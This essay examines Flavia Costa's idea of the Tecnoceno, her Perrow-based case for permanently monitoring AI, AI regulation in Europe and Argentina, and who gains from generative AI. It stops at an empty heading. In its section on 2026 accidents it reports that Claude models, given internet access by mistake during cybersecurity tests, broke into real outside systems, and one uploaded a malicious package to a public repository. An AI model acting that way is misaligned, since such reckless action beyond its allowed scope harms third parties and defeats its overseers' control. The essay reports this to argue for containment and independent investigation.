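# Flavia Costa on generative AI and how to govern it

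## Who Flavia Costa is and what she means by the Tecnoceno

Flavia Costa is an Argentine social scientist who writes in Spanish about technology and politics, and in recent years about generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and sound on request. She holds a doctorate from the University of Buenos Aires, is an associate professor there in the seminar on Informatics and Society, and is a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. She also directs the TecnocenoLab, an interdisciplinary centre that studies art, technology and society. In the 1990s she helped found *Artefacto*, a magazine about the philosophy of technology, and she has translated much of the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's work into Spanish. Taurus published her two books on the subject, *Tecnoceno: Algoritmos, biohackers y nuevas formas de vida* (2021) and *Vidas artificiales: Del accidente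 pandémico a las guerras de la IA* (2026).

Her argument starts from a claim about history. Since about 1950, she holds, people have run technologies powerful enough to alter the whole planet and complex enough that some will fail badly. She counts AI among them. Besides the books, she has worked this out in essays and interviews, of which the main ones are:

- 2019: an interview by Torrano, *We have a time marked by a double process of technology*, on technology, politics and life
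- 23 April 2020: *La pandemia como "accidente normal"*, an essay in the magazine Anfibia that set off the 2021 book
- about 2021: Costa's *Los desafíos del shock de virtualización*, a chapter on the move of daily life online
- 2022: an interview by Osorio, Aulestia Calero and Carrera, *La historia del humano technités y la historia natural, biológica, cósmica*, on her career and the first book
- 2024: Costa's *Cinco propuestas para el Tecnoceno*, an essay she later reworked for Universidad Diego Portales in Chile as *Tecnoceno*
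- 22 July 2024: a long conversation, Costa and Santorcuato, *¿Cómo hacemos de las ruinas el hogar?*
- 25 August 2026: an extract from the second book, Revista Anfibia's *La superinteligencia y la nube de humo*
- 24 October 2026: an interview in the newspaper La Nación by Fernández Irusta, *No estamos en un abismo; estamos en un camino con peligros*
- late 2026: an interview on learning and teaching, Los Andes' *Flavia Costa*; an article on AI in war, Los Andes' *El desarrollo de la IA aplicado a la guerra es peligrosísimo*; and a report of a talk she gave at that newspaper's year-end event, de la Rosa's *Flavia Costa en el Ciclo Pilares*

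### A name for an era

In the 2021 book, Costa defines the Tecnoceno as the epoch in which people, by starting up technologies of high complexity and very high risk, leave traces that expose future generations of humans and other species for thousands of years. Pugliese (2022) quotes this definition in *El malestar digital en la cultura*, a review of the book. Costa's Diego Portales essay defines the Tecnoceno more broadly, as the epoch in which humanity, through technologies of high intensity and high risk, begins to act on the scale of the whole Earth System. Plutonium fits both definitions, but a social network or a chatbot fits the second much more easily, since nobody has shown that it will endanger anyone thousands of years from now.

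She did not invent the word, as she told Osorio and colleagues. The ending "-ceno" ("-cene" in English) marks a geological epoch, and the philosophers Peter Sloterdijk and Jean-Luc Nancy both suggested "Technocene" in short pieces from 2015. Sloterdijk thought "Eurocene", or a "Technocene" that Europeans began, was more apt than "Anthropocene", so he was already using the word to hold Europeans responsible. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg used it the same year, and the sociologist Hermínio Martins soon after. Researchers still discuss the move from "Anthropocene" to "Technocene", as Vallejos does in *Del antropoceno al tecnoceno* (2025).

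The chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the older term, "Anthropocene", in 2000 for an epoch in which human activity changes the Earth's surface and natural systems. They put its start in the Industrial Revolution. Natural scientists tended to attribute these changes to the human species as a whole. Social scientists objected that the inhabitants of Tierra del Fuego, to take Costa's example, are not the ones leaving the ecological footprint. Some of them, such as Jason Moore and the Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa, prefer "Capitalocene". They attribute the changes to capitalist relations of production and move the start back to the beginnings of capitalism.

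Costa narrows the Anthropocene in another way, by focusing on the nuclear industry, petrochemicals, biotechnology and what she calls info-communication technologies. These last are the networks, computers, data systems and media that carry and process information, including AI. Her version also starts later, in the atomic age.

Her main evidence for the date is a set of graphs by the chemist Will Steffen and his team, first published in 2004 and updated in 2015. The update follows twelve social and economic trends and twelve Earth System trends from 1750 to 2010. The first group includes world population, city population, economic output, energy use and tourism, and the second includes carbon dioxide, methane, ocean acidity and tropical forest loss. Almost all the curves climb steeply from around 1950. Steffen called this rise the "great acceleration" and considered its beginning by far the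 most convincing start date for the Anthropocene. Geologists then looked for a matching mark in the ground and found concrete, plastic and radioactive residues in sediments around the world.

Costa gets some of the physics wrong here. She attributes the residues to tests of civil nuclear energy, but the worldwide layer comes mainly from atmospheric weapons tests. She also told Santorcuato that caesium-137 and americium-241 will stay in the sediments for hundreds of thousands of years. Plutonium-239 will last that long, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, but the half-lives of the two isotopes she named are only about 30 and 430 years. Neither error changes the date, but correcting the first puts armies and governments at the origin of the era, where she tends to put industry.

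### What the term adds

In the Diego Portales essay, Costa claims several merits for "Tecnoceno". It fits the chronology of the Anthropocene Working Group, the geologists who prepared the case for the new epoch. It joins the environmental point of view to the technological one, so that the focus is not only on humans. It also indicates where to intervene, which "the age of the human" does not. She had earlier described this to Osorio and colleagues as a jump from the descriptive to the strategic, because the word helps people see where to look if they want to reduce the damage.

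The fourth merit is that, according to Costa, hers is the only perspective that brings info-communication technologies, and therefore AI, into the analysis. People usually call these technologies "soft" because they produce and circulate meaning. She argues that they are also "hard", because submarine cables, satellites and servers are part of the basic infrastructure of a global economy. Without them there would be no instant global communication, no international financial system of the current kind, no just-in-time production and no generative AI. The same equipment also affects what people believe. Her example of a high-risk use is the disinformation industry and its effect on the quality of democracy.

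"Only" is too strong, because one of the twelve social and economic curves in Steffen's 2015 update tracks telecommunications. The graphs Costa relies on therefore already include part of what she says is missing. But that curve measures only the growth of communication, by counting telephone subscriptions. Costa also asks how that growth affects knowledge, opinion and political decisions, so her theory covers AI even where AI leaves little trace in the soil.

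### Two theories of the accident

Costa takes her idea of risk from two authors. One is the French theorist Paul Virilio, who held that whoever invents a technology also invents its specific accident. Trains brought derailments, aeroplanes brought air crashes, and nuclear power brought the uncontrolled release of radiation. Costa can therefore ask what accident any new technology, including AI, brings with it, but Virilio's idea gives her no way to work out how likely that accident is or what would cause it.

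For that she turns to the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the idea of the "normal accident" from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. None of these faults was extraordinary on its own.

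Perrow looked for the explanation in two properties of the system: complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop the sequence once it starts. People have a better chance of understanding or containing a fault when the system has only one of these properties. *Viewpoint*, an essay that applies Perrow's framework to AI, states that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems that run long enough.

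Flores Campos (2023), in *Tecnoceno*, a review of the 2021 book, explains that such accidents are "normal" because they are inherent in the system. The word does not mean that they are frequent. Costa calls them both foreseeable and inevitable, and they can be both. An engineer may know that a type of plant will sooner or later have a serious accident without knowing the day or the sequence of events. Penchansky (2023), in another review called *Tecnoceno*, concludes that people can reduce the risk even if they cannot eliminate it. Perrow took a harsher view and thought that societies should give up some technologies altogether, including nuclear power.

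Costa also borrows Perrow's list of accident victims: operators, other people on site, bystanders, and people not yet born when the accident happens. Her 2021 definition includes future generations because of this fourth group.

### The pandemic as a test case

In an essay of April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Costa applied the theory to the coronavirus. According to Vilardo (2022), in *Apuntes para que la próxima tormenta no nos sorprenda*, she saw the outbreak as a sign of a leap in the scale at which humans act on their environment. Vilardo gives the Chernobyl explosion as another normal accident of the same era. Flores Campos lists the causes Costa names: rapid population growth, especially in cities, extreme inequality, and the human advance into wild habitats, which helps new viruses pass from animals to people. Lerman (2022), in *Teoría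 del accidente*, stresses how connected the world is, with food, money and viruses travelling constantly, so that a small fault can do enormous damage.

Perrow's theory fits pandemics only loosely, because he wrote about systems that people design and operate, and nobody designs or operates a pandemic. Influenza also killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, before any of the technologies that define the Tecnoceno existed. Air travel has since made viruses spread faster, since they can now cross an ocean in hours, and that does resemble tight coupling. The theory therefore helps to explain how Covid-19 spread so fast, but it is much weaker as evidence that high-risk technologies produce pandemics.

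Costa's second idea from those months, "virtualization shock", has held up better. It refers to the sudden move of work, school, medical visits and paperwork onto digital platforms. In her chapter on the subject, Costa explains that "shock" describes both the speed of the change and how people were expected to react, accepting a stopgap because they were confused and exhausted. She compares this with economic shock policies, in which those with the most resources benefit most from a crisis.

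Costa writes that citizens paid for their own telephones, computers, electricity and internet access, and handed over personal data to a few companies whose terms they could not refuse. Meanwhile, more than 40 per cent of the world's population had no internet access at all. She cites Forbes, which reported that twenty-five of the richest people in the world, led by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, added 255 billion dollars to their fortunes in about two months of spring 2020. Part of that gain was a recovery from the crash in share prices that March, but her account of what citizens paid and gave up does not depend on the figure.

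Perrow returns at this point, with a later book. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) he argued that a network is safer when many participants depend on one another than when all of them depend on a few giants, because the first arrangement leaves spare capacity when something fails. Costa derives four first steps for Argentina from this:

- more public infrastructure, such as the submarine cable to Asia planned with Chile and Brazil
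- support for cooperatives and medium-sized firms in the provinces
- locally developed open-source software for public administration
- investment by the big internet companies in health and education

All four are about ownership and dependence. Better engineering hardly comes into it.

Her writing on AI also draws on the shock. In *Funcionar y existir en el mundo*, Tejada Gómez (2026) says one of the central hypotheses of *Vidas artificiales* is that isolation produced extraordinary quantities of data and made many activities depend on platforms, and that generative AI then spread under these conditions. This explains the use of AI more convincingly than its development, because OpenAI described GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020 and had trained it on text collected before the pandemic.

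### Objections

Geologists have since rejected the Anthropocene as a formal unit of geological time. When Santorcuato raised the decision in July 2024, Costa answered that neither the rejection nor the favourable vote of 2019 was final, and that Jan Zalasiewicz, who led the working group, was contesting the rejection. She added that social scientists don't need the label, since they have strong evidence that human activity has pushed parts of the Earth System to or past points of no return, and that a new word always needs many tests before it becomes a technical concept.

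The second half of that reply is sound, but the first half wrongly gives two votes equal weight. The 2019 vote in favor (29 to 4) came from the group preparing the proposal, while the vote against, in 2024, came from the bodies that decide on it. The rejection also weakens the first of the four merits she lists, agreement with the geologists' chronology, because that chronology was part of the failed proposal. Steffen's curves still support 1950, but as a historical argument without geological authority.

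Another worry is that the name "Tecnoceno", by attributing the era to technology, may hide the people who own and direct that technology. The environmental historian Marco Armiero argues more generally, in an interview with Gorostiza (2024), *Historias del Wasteoceno*, that attention to a "thing", whether carbon dioxide, waste or fossil fuel, hides the social relations that produce it. Costa's answer is that different people can work on different problems. She told Osorio and colleagues that people can of course also act on capitalism, and wished those who work on the Capitalocene every success. She told Santorcuato that the terms do not compete, because each marks out a field in which people can act.

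This defence works for the book but less well for the word "Tecnoceno". Penchansky reports that Costa blames political and economic decisions for the concentration of wealth and the destruction of ecosystems, and that she lists the richest people in the world by name. Costa says the word indicates where to intervene, but her own four steps begin with who owns the cables and who writes the software, which a reader could not guess from the name. Sloterdijk's phrase "begun by Europeans" at least identifies who acted.

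The academic reviews of the 2021 book are mostly admiring. The substantive criticism comes from Flores Campos, who thinks that Costa at times loses the larger argument in the details, with a journalistic tone and long lists and names in place of a general philosophy of technology. The book's origins may explain some of this. Costa told Osorio and colleagues that two of its three central chapters came out of research on algorithms and genetic surveillance from 2017 to 2019, and that she wrote the prologue and epilogue during the pandemic. She thus used the theory of accidents to frame work that was already under way.

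Flores Campos also regrets the absence of the philosopher Hans Jonas, and notes that Günther Anders, who wrote on the atomic age, appears only in the epigraphs. Jonas's absence matters more, because his best-known book is about what the living owe to people who do not yet exist. Costa defines her era by the danger to those people but does not say what anyone owes them.

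## How she argues from accidents to permanent monitoring of AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year generative AI had become Costa's main subject. Costa and Mónaco, in *Tecnopolíticas digitales y gobierno de los públicos en el siglo XXI*, named AI as the line of research that would occupy them in the years ahead. From July to November 2023 she directed a study of it for Argentina's national government. Two members of her team, Alejandro Covello and Iago Novidelsky, came from the country's transport safety board, which investigates accidents. In September, partway through the work, she explained her argument in an interview with the newspaper Página/12. Its steps are:

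1. AI is a "metatechnology", a technology that works inside many others.
2. Its accidents therefore differ from one use to another, and it has no typical accident as trains have derailments.
3. The law acts after the harm, when it looks for someone to hold responsible.
4. For a high-risk technology, that is too late.
5. Teams from several disciplines must therefore test AI systems during development and keep watching them in use, as authorities already do with aircraft, medicines and food.

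The conclusion is reasonable, but the claim about law is weaker than the rest.

### A technology inside other technologies

*Desafíos de la Inteligencia Artificial generativa*, an academic paper by Costa, Mónaco and colleagues (2023), gives "metatechnology" three meanings. The Argentine researcher Ariel Vercelli uses it to point out that people often cannot separate an AI system from the device or service that contains it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses it for technologies that operate or regulate other technologies. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl use it to mean a technology for producing new knowledge.

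Vercelli's and Floridi's meanings matter most for accidents. A fault in a trading program can cause a market crash, and a fault in a program that advises judges can keep someone in jail. When AI controls other machines, a fault in the AI is also a fault in those machines. Costa and colleagues conclude that one general AI law cannot be enough, because data protection, copyright, labour and environmental law each cover part of the same system.

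Costa's premise that each use of AI has its own accidents is right about the harms but less so about their causes. Electricity, like AI, is used in almost everything, yet electrical accidents have common causes, and engineers write common standards to prevent them. AI systems also share causes of failure: they pick up biases from their data, state falsehoods confidently, and are optimised for what developers measured even when that differs from what they intended. Someone who had investigated such a fault in a hospital could recognise it in a bank, which is a good reason to have the single specialised team of AI investigators that Costa wants. Her premise would instead support letting hospitals and banks investigate their own accidents.

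### Three examples

One of Costa's examples is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An American fund company began using a program to sell futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, much of that within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop this cycle of selling.

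The crash fits Perrow's theory well, since the programs interacted in a way nobody had planned and too fast for anyone to step in. It is a weaker example of an AI accident, because the selling program followed a simple fixed rule and learned nothing.

Her second case is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

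Both statements can be true at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 40 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool marks 60 per cent of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60 per cent of the people it marks reoffend. In the first group it marks 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who do not reoffend. In the second it marks 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, or 27 per cent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. COMPAS may therefore have worked as its makers intended and still have done what ProPublica objected to. Monitoring can reveal the two error rates, but somebody has to decide which matters more.

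The third example, the Dutch system SyRI, contains a factual error. Costa and colleagues write that SyRI, which the government used from 2014 to 2019 to detect welfare fraud, left about 10,000 families in difficulty by stopping their aid and demanding repayment. They add that the scandal brought down the governing coalition. The Página/12 interview gives the number of families as 25,000.

This merges two affairs. SyRI combined records from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The families and the resignation belong to the childcare benefits scandal. By a common estimate, the tax authority wrongly accused 26,000 parents of fraud, and it often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. It had its own risk model, which counted foreign nationality against applicants.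 Mark Rutte's government resigned over this scandal in January 2021.

The correction also affects Costa's argument. The judges in The Hague stopped SyRI because it was opaque and lacked safeguards, without waiting for a family to prove a financial loss, so in this case the law did not come too late. The childcare scandal supports her better. Much of the damage came from a rule that parents had to repay the whole allowance after a small mistake, and from the officials and judges who applied it for years. Testing only the software would have missed most of that.

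### One accident per million operations

Costa's benchmark for safety is one accident per million operations. Airlines come close to this, with roughly one accident per million flights in recent years, according to the International Air Transport Association. But aviation can use such a figure because both terms are defined. An operation is a flight, and an accident, under international rules, means that someone has died or been seriously injured, or that the aircraft has suffered major damage or gone missing.

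AI has no such agreed definitions. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If each performed one operation a week, Costa's rate would allow 1,200 accidents a week, or more than 60,000 a year. That many wrong dates in school essays would hardly matter, but that many deaths would be a catastrophe. It is just as unclear what counts as an operation, since a single request to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may set off thousands of actions.

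The team's report to the government, Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial*, contains part of a solution. It reproduces the European Union's definition of a "serious incident", which covers:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

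The report also tells risk managers to assess probability, severity and exposure, but the benchmark covers only probability. An average rate is also a weaker measure for AI, because a fault in a popular model can affect all its users at once, while a pilot's mistake affects one aircraft.

### Does the law come too late?

In their paper, Costa and her colleagues distinguish a legal approach to accidents from a systemic one. Lawyers and safety investigators both look for the cause of a failure, but lawyers do so to assign responsibility, which leads to a penalty or compensation, while investigators do so to strengthen the system, which leads to recommendations. Costa and her colleagues call the approaches complementary and ask for "defences in depth", meaning safeguards at several points, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident.

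This distinction is real and useful. International rules make prevention the sole aim of an air accident investigation, partly because people who fear punishment hide what they know. But Costa's argument fails when she moves from a difference of purpose to a difference of timing, because the industries she uses as models all depend on laws that act before any harm occurs. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an authority has certified its design, and a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Her claim would hold if it were limited to criminal and civil liability, which do mostly come after the harm.

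Prior approval can also fail. American regulators left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI rules carry the same risk. In their report, Costa and colleagues note that the voluntary framework for managing AI risk published by the American standards agency NIST in January 2023 recommends that a system ideally be tested by people who did not build it, but does not require this. Under the EU's AI Act, too, the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A stronger form of Costa's complaint would be that laws are often passed in time but let companies assess themselves.

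On ethics, Costa's team follows the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who argued in 2019 that ethical principles alone guarantee little. The team wants binding accountability and independent audits. It also cites Mittelstadt's suggestion that states license the developers of high-risk AI, as they license other professions whose mistakes can do great harm.

### The European, Argentine and Jujuy rules

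In their report, Costa and her colleagues prefer the European law to the other rules they examine. They call it "proactive" because it sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. For others, such as AI in hiring or essential services, developers must document the system, assess it before sale and follow up afterwards. For some lower-risk uses, the law requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. They call the American approach "reactive" because it leaves risk management to companies. That label is slightly unfair, because a company can follow a voluntary framework before anything goes wrong.

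The team worked from the 2021 proposal and the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, and the final law of 2024 differs in places. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which the report singles out, became 15 days in ordinary cases, with shorter limits for deaths and serious disruption of infrastructure. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which are closest to the monitoring Costa wants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

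Costa and colleagues approve of the attention that Argentina's *Recomendaciones para una inteligencia artificial fiable* (June 2023) pay to a system's whole life, from design to disposal, and of the document's rule that a human being must always be ultimately responsible. They object that the recommendations are voluntary and provide for neither monitoring nor the investigation of accidents. They also found nine offices of the national executive running AI initiatives without coordination. They propose, among other measures, a risk scale like the European one, authorities to certify and monitor systems, and a permanent team to investigate incidents, perhaps in a planned national AI centre.

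Javier Milei became president in December 2023, within weeks of the report's completion, and has since courted technology companies by promising light regulation. The report's recommendations are still not binding. The report mentions an earlier national AI plan, from 2019, that lapsed after a change of government and the pandemic. Permanent monitoring would need an institution that outlasts the government that creates it, and the report offers little on how to build one.

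Costa's criticism of the province of Jujuy is too harsh. In 2023 Jujuy included an article on AI, Article 76, in its new constitution. Costa told Página/12 that the article funds AI development but promises only debate about the risks. Yet the passage that she and her colleagues quote in the report gives everyone the right to use AI and subjects AI systems to principles such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination. It also guarantees access to the courts when a system violates someone's rights, and lets people request a human review. These provisions go beyond debate, although most of them help people only after a system has harmed them. The article also applies in only one province, far from the companies that build the large models.

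The team addresses this problem of reach by dividing AI into three scales. The "macro" scale covers companies such as OpenAI and Google, which Argentina can influence only indirectly. The "meso" scale covers national, provincial and municipal governments, where the team thinks public policy can do most. The "micro" scale covers specific applications, which in principle do not seem to need special rules. One micro example is the monitoring of patients in intensive care, where a fault could kill someone within minutes. The size of the organisation using an AI system is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone should watch it.

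### Whose values?

Monitors need to know what counts as good behaviour. For this, Costa turns to alignment, the work of making AI systems act on intended values. Her paper with colleagues first describes alignment as directing systems according to the goals and interests of their designers, and later as agreement with human and social values. A system can meet one description but not the other. For example, SyRI served the purpose the Dutch government had given it, but the court still found the legislation behind it unlawful.

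Costa therefore wants an open debate about which values developers should build in. She also appeals to Paul Christiano, an American researcher who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. In his best-known definition, from 2018, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants, so a model that tries to help a fraudster commit fraud is aligned with the fraudster. Christiano deliberately left aside the question of which values to build in, and Costa is right that someone has to settle it separately.

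A debate that produced only a list of values would not settle the matter. Argentina's recommendations already contain such a list, taken from UNESCO, which includes safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. Hardly anyone opposes these values, but they become difficult to apply when they conflict or when one of them has two reasonable meanings, as fairness does in the case of COMPAS. The public would then have to decide which errors are worse and who should bear them.

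Even a good decision would not solve the technical problem. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot specify every wanted or unwanted behaviour, and that a model may pursue an easier substitute for the intended goal. Some unwanted goals may become visible only when people use the system in new situations.

### The accidents of 2026

In late 2026 Costa was still describing AI as a danger that people can manage. La Nación took the headline of Fernández Irusta's interview from her remark that we are not in an abyss but on a road with dangers. According to de la Rosa, her December talk dealt with the challenges of governing AI, and Revista Anfibia describes AI governance as one of the subjects of her new book.

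Some accidents that year were of a kind her 2023 examples did not include. Between 30 July and 9 September, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

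Perrow's theory explains part of this. Several things had to go wrong together: the network was open, the instructions were false, and the models did not stop when the evidence contradicted those instructions. The false instructions resemble the misleading control-room light at Three Mile Island. But these accidents were hardly inevitable, because isolating the network would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models inferred about their surroundings.

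The incidents are a problem for Costa's scheme because they happened during testing, the stage that should catch dangers before they reach the public. Testing a powerful system can itself be dangerous, as at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a safety test. Aviation authorities treat test flights as hazardous and set special conditions for them. The tests Costa calls for during development similarly need rules for containing them and someone to watch them while they run.

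They also reveal a gap in the law that supports her general suspicion better than her own examples do. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. These tests reached the real world by mistake, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the exemption covers them. The European Commission may soon take a position. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

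These cases most strongly support her proposal for a permanent team of investigators. Anthropic published an assessment of its own models. By contrast, after an air crash the manufacturer assists, but in most countries an independent body directs the investigation and publishes the findings so that other manufacturers can learn from them. An Argentine team could not direct such an investigation of Anthropic, because companies of that kind operate at a scale that Costa and her colleagues consider largely beyond their country's reach. But it could study what foreign investigators publish and warn the Argentine hospitals, courts and ministries that use the same models.

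## What generative AI takes from society, and who gains

Costa's argument about ownership starts from the fact that the models Argentine hospitals, courts and ministries use come from abroad but were trained partly on text Argentines wrote. A language model needs a great deal of computing power, neural networks that find patterns in text, and the writing of a vast number of internet users. She asks who extracts this shared knowledge, who owns it afterwards and who sets the priorities for its use. She concludes that societies should democratize both the knowledge and the tools.

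### A society in the data

Costa and colleagues adopt the phrase "artificial society" to describe what goes into generative AI and what comes out. Computer scientists create the hardware and processing methods, but the data come from social life. Companies collect conversations in many languages, figures of speech, emotional reactions and relations between people, largely through platforms. The models output the same things, so they also "produce society". Because linguists, sociologists and political scientists study this material, the team wants them to learn how the systems work and then help develop and monitor the models.

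The phrase describes the material accurately, but it could suggest that a model contains society in its true proportions, which GPT-3 did not. About 93 per cent of the words in its training data were English and less than 1 per cent were Spanish. OpenAI also gave extra weight to web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in popular posts. Later models cover more languages, but English still dominates the public web.

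Costa says that about 65 per cent of people worldwide are online, and more than 80 per cent in the Southern Cone (Argentina, Chile and Uruguay). These figures measure internet access, not how much of people's writing ended up in a model. Together with the language figures, they suggest that AI will affect the Southern Cone far more than the region has shaped its contents. The complaint is as much that too little was taken from the region as that too much was, and it relates more to her question about priorities than to the one about ownership.

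### What contributors can claim

Even if a model has learned from the writing of millions of people, that does not show whether its owner owes them anything, or how much. A novelist learns from other novelists' books without owing them a share of the royalties. Text also differs from lithium, which Costa gives as an example of what Latin America supplies to richer countries, because copying a web page does not use it up the way mining depletes a deposit.

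Paying people in proportion to the text they contributed would give each of them little in any case. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who had published a million words online, about ten novels' worth, would have contributed perhaps 1.5 million tokens, or one ten-millionth of the total. If Meta divided a billion dollars by volume of text, that person would receive 100 dollars, and most people would receive less than one dollar.

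In the best-known American case, federal judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training of models on books was lawful, but that its library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The payment depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, not on how much the books had contributed to its models. People who only wrote posts and comments have no comparable claim.

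Costa has better grounds than contribution, including consent. She and her colleagues describe the digital world as a *mundoambiente*, a "world-environment" that people live in and cannot simply opt out of, since they may need it even to apply for a compulsory document. If people had no real choice about using the platforms, companies can hardly argue that users gave their words away freely.

Dependence is an even stronger reason to democratize generative AI tools. If everyone comes to need them for work and school, then everyone has a claim to use them, including the third of humanity that, by Costa's figures, was offline and wrote nothing for the models to learn from. This reasoning holds without anyone having to calculate who wrote what.

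The AI companies are inconsistent about learning from other people's text. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If learning from public writing creates no debt, it is hard to see why learning from a chatbot's answers should, apart from the contract customers accept.

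### Work

Costa holds that jobs and equity should not be sacrificed for productivity. Her interview with Osorio and colleagues had already covered new forms of precarious work driven by technology. In 2024 she told Santorcuato that many of the software industry's outsourced programmers and the people who train AI are in Latin America. These trainers have a clearer claim than someone who only posted online, because a company hired them to train AI and set their pay.

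The evidence from 2026 supports her worry about equity better than her worry about the number of jobs. *No Widespread Displacement...*, an August 2026 Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

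The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising quickly, and employers under pressure often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs removes only part of this problem, because technology companies, whose jobs are among the most exposed, had also hired heavily during the pandemic. But if AI does explain the gap, beginners are losing out while established staff keep their jobs, and that can happen without any rise in a country's overall unemployment.

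All three studies come from rich countries. For Latin America, Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta estimated in *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), a paper for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, that generative AI could fully automate 2 to 5 per cent of jobs and make another 8 to 14 per cent more productive. Poor digital access would keep nearly half the workers in the second group from benefiting. Costa and her colleagues cite a more optimistic projection, from the Inter-American Development Bank in 2020, that adopting AI could raise the region's output by 14 per cent, but that figure doesn't show who would receive the income. Because digital access is so uneven in the region, widening access to AI tools is itself a labour policy, though it doesn't help people whose jobs disappear.

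### Learning and teaching

In November 2026 Los Andes based a headline on Costa's remark that AI changes what we know and how we know it, and also affects how we learn and teach. She had explained part of this to Santorcuato using astronomy as an example. Astronomers do not process all the data from the Hubble telescope themselves. They are good at their work because they understand the instruments that process it, and she wants social scientists to understand the tools that now map society just as well.

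Costa fears what she calls, borrowing from Virilio, an "accident of time". Machines keep what they have learned and share it instantly, while each generation of people starts from zero. Machines may therefore accumulate information that nobody can trace to its origin, and the skill of opening such black boxes may itself pass to machines. Her paper with colleagues lists a related risk, the "securitization of knowledge", their term for expert knowledge ending up in fewer and fewer hands.

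An experiment in Turkish secondary schools shows how this might begin. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand students mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed the harm. How a school introduces AI therefore matters a great deal. This supports Costa's point about teaching, but not a general fear that AI makes people learn less. The same difficulty appears outside school in the hiring figures, because beginners usually become experts by doing the routine work that a firm can most easily hand to AI.

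Costa spoke in Mendoza at the start of December 2026, at the year-end event of the newspaper Los Andes. The newspaper had announced a talk on the ethical, social and geopolitical dilemmas of AI, and de la Rosa lists the concentration of power among its subjects. The headline of de la Rosa's report quotes Costa as saying that we are "borderline exitosos", roughly "successful borderline cases", adapted to this new technical environment.

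The remark recalls an idea from her conversation with Santorcuato. She said that people have carried a constant "communication debt" of unanswered messages since the pandemic, and that a system under such pressure starts to work differently when it reaches its limit, rather than breaking. On this reading, "borderline exitosos" are people who cope, but only at the edge of what they can bear. She offered the idea in 2024 without measurements, as a conjecture, and it is still a conjecture.

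### Who holds the data, the computers and the capital

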